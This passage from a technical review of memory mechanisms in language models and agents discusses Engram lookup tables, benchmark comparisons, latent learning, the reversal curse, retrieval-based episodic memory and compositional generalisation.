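Many large language models are mixtures of experts. They contain many small feed-forward networks, the experts, and send each token through only a few of them. Cheng and colleagues compared a model that had 72 experts to one that had 55 experts and an Engram table of 5.7 billion parameters. Both had 26.7 billion parameters in total, used 3.8 billion for each token, and trained on the same 262 billion tokens in the same order. A third model had an Engram table of 18.5 billion parameters, which made it larger overall. The results table gives scores in percent.

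| Test | 72 experts | 55 experts + Engram | 55 experts + larger Engram |
|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA (facts, many of them obscure) | 19.2 | 19.4 | 21.2 |
| TriviaQA (general knowledge) | 48.8 | 50.7 | 51.8 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 57.4 | 60.4 | 60.6 |
| BBH (varied reasoning tasks) | 50.9 | 55.9 | 57.5 |
| ARC-Challenge (science questions) | 70.1 | 73.8 | 76.4 |
| DROP (reasoning about a passage) | 55.7 | 59.0 | 60.7 |
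| HumanEval (programming) | 37.8 | 40.8 | 38.4 |
| MATH (mathematics problems) | 28.3 | 30.7 | 30.6 |

(The paper's abstract gives the gain on MMLU as 3.4 points, but its results table gives 3.0.)

Engram's gains over a model of equal size were, surprisingly for a lookup table, smallest on the two tests of plain factual recall and largest on reasoning. Cheng and colleagues think that with the table, the early layers do less of the work of recognising names and phrases, which leaves more layers for reasoning. Their finding that names were represented in the fifth layer of the Engram model much as they were in about the twelfth layer of the model without it supports this explanation.

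The table helps only as a complement to the experts. In smaller models, Cheng and colleagues divided the parameters not used for a given token between the experts and the table in different proportions. Prediction was best when the table got 20 to 25 percent of them and worsened as its share grew further.

Engram also improved recall from long texts, although it stores nothing from them. Cheng and colleagues trained both models further on texts of about 32,000 tokens, starting the Engram model from an earlier point in its training, where it predicted text as well as the comparison model. The Engram model then scored 97.0 percent at retrieving several facts hidden in a text, against 84.2 for the comparison model, but 97.6 against 100 at retrieving a single fact. The improvement probably occurs because attention has more capacity for distant tokens when a table handles the nearby ones. The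 test texts were about as long as those in the extra training, so these results, unlike those for FwPKM, do not show extrapolation to longer texts.

Other researchers found smaller benefits. In *Memory Grafting*, Cheng, Guan and colleagues (2026) trained models of 2.8 billion parameters, which averaged 52.4 percent with Engram and 52.0 percent with experts alone. At 0.92 billion parameters, Engram did slightly worse, averaging 45.0 percent against 45.6 percent for experts alone. That deficit comes entirely from one set of yes-or-no questions, without which Engram would lead by 44.8 percent to 44.3 percent. Their own design, which fills the table for common phrases with vectors from another, already trained language model, did better than both, averaging 53.9 percent in the larger models.

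### Engram in released models

DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a mixture-of-experts model with 552 billion parameters, on September 10, 2026 (DeepSeek, 2026). Its architecture includes Engram, according to the technical report, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026). Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next has a similar layer. *On the Design of Qwen3.8-Next Architecture* (2026) cites the Engram paper and reports that the layer's tables have 51 billion parameters, in addition to the 125 billion in the rest of the model. It also reports that larger tables kept improving text prediction, while scores on other tests levelled off.

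In *Let the Gate Decide*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) examined both models. DeepSeek's model stores 768 million rows of 256 numbers, or about 197 billion parameters. It looks up sequences of two, three and four tokens and omits the convolution. Qwen's model stores 320 million rows of 160 numbers and looks up sequences of two and three tokens, without merging spelling variants.

The gates in DeepSeek's model open mainly for rare names. In the question "Who is the author of The Pianoplayers?", one gate was 0.035 at the word "The" and between 0.20 and 0.26 on the three tokens of "Pianoplayers". The gates also depend on context. For the phrase "a good", the sum of the squared gates was 57 times as high in a sentence about the key to a good holiday as in one about a good and clear reason.

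When the researchers set all the rows to zero, DeepSeek's score on PopQA fell from 52.4 to 15.6 percent, and Qwen's fell from 39.6 to 26.7. DeepSeek's answers were still well formed, but the facts in them were wrong. Cheng and colleagues had found much the same when they switched off Engram in their own model, which kept 29 percent of its TriviaQA score but 93 percent of its score on a reading test.

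These tests show where a trained model stores facts, but not how many more facts it can recall because of the table. In the comparison at equal size, the model without Engram did almost as well on PopQA, so it must have stored most of the same facts elsewhere. A model trained with a table comes to depend on it, so removing the table afterward exaggerates its benefit.

### New words and new rules

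Better scores on knowledge and reasoning tests don't show that a memory helps with new objects or rules. The questions may be new, but the researchers didn't hold particular objects or rules out of training, whereas Hill and colleagues held out objects and Webb and colleagues held out characters. Engram's reasoning gains could come from the layers it frees, even if it is no better at applying a rule to unfamiliar symbols.

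The evaluation of FwPKM comes closer to such a test. The codes and numbers in the stories were random, so the model had to link pairs it could not have learned in training, much as Hill and colleagues' agent had to link a new name to an object. But the codes consisted of familiar characters, and the model only had to repeat the number, not infer a rule or recognise a new kind of object.

Engram's tables can't make such links. If a conversation introduces "dax" as the name of a vase, the hash still selects rows for phrases that contain the word, but training either fitted those rows to other phrases or hardly changed them. A low gate value can suppress the irrelevant content, but the model can't store the new meaning in the table, so it has to find the link through attention to the earlier sentence.

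## Retrieved episodes and latent learning

Latent learning means picking up information that is irrelevant to the current task but useful for a later one. In *Latent learning*, Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025) argue that neural networks are bad at this when they rely on slow weights alone, and that an episodic memory can help by bringing old experiences back into the context. In their experiments, networks that received relevant past episodes could answer questions and reach goals that ordinary training had not prepared them for. But the researchers chose the episodes themselves, so the results don't show whether a key/value search would have found the right ones.

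The idea comes from maze experiments that Blodgett reported in 1929 and Tolman later developed. Rats that were neither hungry nor thirsty ignored the food and water they came across. When they returned to the maze hungry or thirsty, they rushed to the right places, so they had learned the locations before they had any use for them. Damage to the hippocampus impairs this ability in some experiments but not in others. (*Unrewarded Exploration in Large Language Models Reveals Latent Learning from Psychology* (2026) uses the term differently, for language models that improve through practice without reward before rewards are introduced.)

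### Plato and Aristotle

Language models have a similar difficulty, known as the reversal curse. After training on "Plato taught Aristotle", a model can usually answer "Whom did Plato teach?" but not "Who taught Aristotle?" If the sentence is in its context, the model can answer both questions.

Lampinen and colleagues describe such cases with an input $x$ (here the sentence), a task cue $t$ (the question) and a correct answer $f(x,t)$. Let $t'$ be the reverse question and $x'$ an empty context. They predict the following results after training on the forward question:

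| Question | Sentence in context | Empty context |
|---|---|---|
| Who did Plato teach? | $f(x,t)$: correct | $f(x',t)$: correct |
| Who taught Aristotle? | $f(x,t')$: correct | $f(x',t')$: usually wrong |

Only the last case tests latent learning. The model has stored the fact and has learned to reverse facts, but it can't reverse this one. Gradient descent changed its weights to produce "Aristotle" in response to "Plato", and training never required the reverse. Retrieving the original sentence from memory turns this case into the one to its left, which the model can handle.

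Kohonen's matrix memory also recalls in only one direction. If Plato is the key $k$ and Aristotle the value $v$, a query with $v$ returns $v\,(k \cdot v)$, which is zero if the two vectors are orthogonal. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result for a simplified one-layer transformer. After training on facts in one direction, the model gives every candidate answer to the reverse question the same score.

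### Codebooks, reversals and mazes

Lampinen and colleagues trained networks from scratch on four benchmarks, with and without what they call oracle retrieval. In the oracle condition, they placed three to seven past episodes before the current input during both training and testing. At least one of these episodes was relevant, and usually some were random. In the text tasks, the networks did not have to predict the retrieved text, so both versions learned from the same number of tokens.

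The first benchmark has 4,096 codebooks, each of which translates 40 input symbols into symbols from a set of 128. For every codebook, the training data contained its definition, 64 encoded messages, and 64 more preceded by the definition. In some codebooks, certain symbols appeared in the definition but never in a message. The test was to encode a message made up only of these symbols, without the definition in context. The network without retrieval could recite the definition and could encode the message when the definition was in context. On the test, it scored close to zero without retrieval and did very well with it.

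The second benchmark consists of 20,000 facts, such as "X contains Y", about 1,000 invented entities. Training included the reverse of 19,800 of them. Even with these examples, the network without retrieval again scored close to zero on the remaining 200 reversals, while the network with retrieval got most of them right.

Retrieval helped less on the third benchmark, which consists of multiple-choice questions about a hierarchy of 1,100 invented entities. Some questions reverse a fact, and others require combining two facts. The network without retrieval still did fairly well when it could guess from associations, much as someone who knows that other birds have wings might guess that eagles do too. When the wrong options had similar associations, both networks did worse, and the advantage of retrieval became clearer but was still modest.

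The fourth benchmark is modelled on the rat experiments. An agent moves through mazes that each contain 20 objects, but it sees only the five-by-five area around it. In each maze, 15 objects served as goals during training, while the agent often passed the other five but was never sent to them. One group of agents learned from rewards in 3,072 mazes, and another learned to imitate optimal routes in 100 smaller mazes. Retrieval significantly improved both groups' success at reaching the five objects that had never been goals, but they still reached these far less often than the trained goals. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that planning a long route from memory is harder than recalling a single fact.

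The agents trained by reward, with and without retrieval, also had to reconstruct what they saw. A training target that let them ignore the other objects therefore can't explain their failures.

Two control experiments suggest that the retrieved content caused the gains. Training on much larger batches of text without retrieval did not help with codebooks or reversals. Retrieving irrelevant episodes did not help with reversals either, although the network and the amount of retrieved text were the same. These results show the benefit of remembering the right episode more directly than most of the agent experiments do. They do not test the use of separate columns for keys and values, because the researchers selected the episodes themselves instead of having the system search for them.

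### Learning to use a retrieved episode

Besides having the right episode in context, the networks needed training examples in which one part of the context helped with another. In the reversal benchmark, one example in eight contained both a fact and its reverse. When Lampinen and colleagues removed these examples, the network with retrieval got only about 12 percent of the held-out reversals right. After the corresponding change to the codebook data, the network's score on that benchmark fell to about 6 percent.

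The same was true of the agents trained by reward. They normally pursued five goals in a row in the same maze, so what they saw on the way to one could help them reach the next. Agents given only one goal per episode failed to reach the unfamiliar goals, even with retrieval. Lampinen and colleagues suspect that a lack of such examples also explains the small gains on the multiple-choice questions.

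The variety of mazes also mattered. With 100 mazes instead of 3,072, agents trained by reward did not generalise well even with retrieval. Agents trained by imitation did benefit from retrieval with only 100 mazes, and the researchers don't know why.

### When the memory has to search

A real memory has to find the relevant episode among many others. For the imitation task, Lampinen and colleagues selected episodes that took place in the same maze, included the goal object and began near the agent's current position. A key/value memory could make this selection only if its keys contained all that information. Latent learning makes this especially difficult because the memory writes the key before anyone knows what the episode will be useful for. For example, a key that recorded only the goal of a past search would not help the agent find the other objects along the way. Reversals are an easy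 case, since "Who taught Aristotle?" shares two words with "Plato taught Aristotle".

Retrieving more episodes is not a simple fix for this. The journal version of the paper (Lampinen et al., 2026) adds a test in which performance fell as the number of retrieved episodes grew.

*GENESIS* (D'Alessandro, D'Amato and colleagues, 2026), a model of human memory, has to search its stored entries, and does so by cosine similarity. One network, which stands for the cortex, learns to compress images of coloured digits into embeddings, which are the values. A second network, which stands for the hippocampus, compresses the embeddings further to make the keys.

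In one simulation, the model stored between 5 and 200 images and had to match a test image to its own entry. Accuracy fell as the list grew and as the keys were compressed, though compressing the keys did not necessarily make the memories less detailed. Compressing the embeddings blurred the retrieved images, which looked more like typical digits of their kind. Keys and values can therefore fail in different ways, which is harder to reproduce in a memory that does not separate them.

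For recalling lists in order, D'Alessandro and colleagues added a vector for the time $t$ to the item's embedding $h$:

$$k = \left[\phi\,\frac{t}{\lVert t\rVert},\; (1-\phi)\,\frac{h}{\lVert h\rVert}\right]$$

The number $\phi$ sets how much time counts compared with content. Apart from a factor that is the same for all entries, the similarity of two keys is $\phi^2$ times the similarity of their times plus $(1-\phi)^2$ times the similarity of their contents. Suppose that the next item on a list has a time similarity of 0.9 to the current one and a content similarity of 0, while a later item that looks much like the current one has 0.3 and 0.8. With $\phi = 0.8$, they score 0.58 and 0.22, so the model recalls the next item. With $\phi = 0.3$, they score 0.08 and 0.42, so it recalls the later one. The best value of $\phi$ depends on the question, but here the researchers chose it.

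Another solution is to let a language model decide what to search for. *Multimodal Filesystem Memory For Long-Horizon Embodied Agents* (Su, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives agents an index in which each entry lists cues, such as an episode's time, place, action and outcome, and points to the original images and records. The cues serve as keys and the records as values. For example, an agent can look up an earlier visit to a cave and inspect the old image for a detail that no one described.

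With GPT-6 Astra as the language model, the agent reached 16 of 24 milestones on the way to defeating the Ender Dragon in Minecraft, against an average of 12.7 for the best rival. On tasks in KiCad, a program for designing circuit boards, its mean reward was 0.440, against 0.400 for the best rival and 0.267 without persistent memory. However, this memory also holds the agent's notes, plans and procedures, so the scores don't show how much of the gain came from details that had once seemed irrelevant.

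*Externalise the Memory* (2026) compared retrieval with training the same kind of experience into an agent's weights. Adding retrieval to an agent with fixed weights raised its success rate by 34 percentage points. An agent with retrieval also outperformed one trained to imitate a teacher that had a memory, by 23 points. Only the second comparison was the planned test, and its two agents also had different weights.

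### Reversing facts without retrieval

Lampinen and colleagues stress that networks often generalise well from their weights, sometimes even to out-of-distribution data. In one study they cite, models learned from separate documents that a chatbot called Pangolin answers in German and that a company called Latent AI makes Pangolin. When asked to respond as Latent AI's chatbot, the models could answer in German. Lampinen and colleagues suspect that associations cued the answer, and note that success rates in such studies are usually low. They also expect retrieval to work best alongside other methods, such as training on extra examples that state what the original data imply, although creating those examples requires guessing in advance which questions will matter.

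Changing how a model trains can also solve the reversal benchmark. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) trained models to fill in hidden parts of each sentence. Hiding "Plato" in "Plato taught Aristotle" makes a model predict Plato from Aristotle. Two versions of this method got 100 and 99.5 percent of the held-out reversals right, while ordinary next-word training scored close to zero. When the first name in a sentence was never hidden, accuracy fell to zero. On facts about fictional celebrities, the two versions scored 86.4 and 45.0 percent.

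Coda-Forno and colleagues conclude that the models probably learned a fact and its reverse as two separate entries, much as a memory with fixed columns has to store a pair twice. The models' internal activity for a fact was far from their activity for its reverse, and a simple classifier could not find a consistent step from one to the other.

Ma and colleagues made a smaller change, adding sentences such as "The name of Alice is Alice" to the training data. These sentences contain no new facts about how people are related, but adding them raised a billion-parameter language model's success rate on reversals from almost zero to as much as 50 percent.

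A model can also search for facts stored in its own weights. Chaudhry, Thiagarajan and Lampinen (2026), in *Improving Latent Generalization Using Test-time Compute*, trained Gemini 2.5 Flash to reason at length before answering. On some questions that required combining two facts, it did about as well as when it had all the training documents in context. Pure reversals remained much harder. When asked which fictional celebrity fitted a description, the model recalled names one at a time and checked what it knew about each, so it used the stored facts only in the direction it had learned them. It did better than a model that answered directly but clearly worse than one with the documents in context, partly because it sometimes failed to think of the right name or misremembered a description.

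### New combinations of familiar parts

Episodic memory seems less necessary for combining things the network already knows. D'Alessandro and colleagues left one of 50 digit-colour pairs, such as red fives, out of training, and then had the cortical network draw it without using the episodic memory. They repeated this for every pair, and a separate classifier accurately recognised the new images.

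In a further simulation, the cortical network drew a new digit by combining the shape of one stored digit with the colour of another. The drawings were closer to the stored images than digits the network drew without using a memory, as expected, since the drawings reused the exact shape of a stored digit. The memory contributed detail, but the ability to draw the new combination came from slow weights.

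Xu, Dai and Zhang (2026), in *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory*, argue that retrieval can even be an inefficient way to learn how concepts combine. Suppose that there are $k$ concepts, and that a model with frozen weights gets at most a share $\bar{\alpha}$ of combinations right when they are missing from its memory. To reach an overall accuracy of $1-\delta$, which is higher than $\bar{\alpha}$, it needs at least

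$$n \geq \frac{1-\delta-\bar{\alpha}}{1-\bar{\alpha}} \cdot \frac{k(k-1)}{2}$$

stored examples. With 100 concepts, a target of 90 percent and 60 percent accuracy on missing combinations, that is about 3,700 of the 4,950 possible pairs. Doubling the number of concepts roughly quadruples the requirement. A network that learns the rule in its weights may need far fewer examples if the rule is simple.

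The bound does not apply if the model can work out the rule from a few retrieved examples. Xu and colleagues have not tested their argument on leading models. They recommend retrieval for particular experiences and further training for skills that an agent should keep even when it retrieves nothing.
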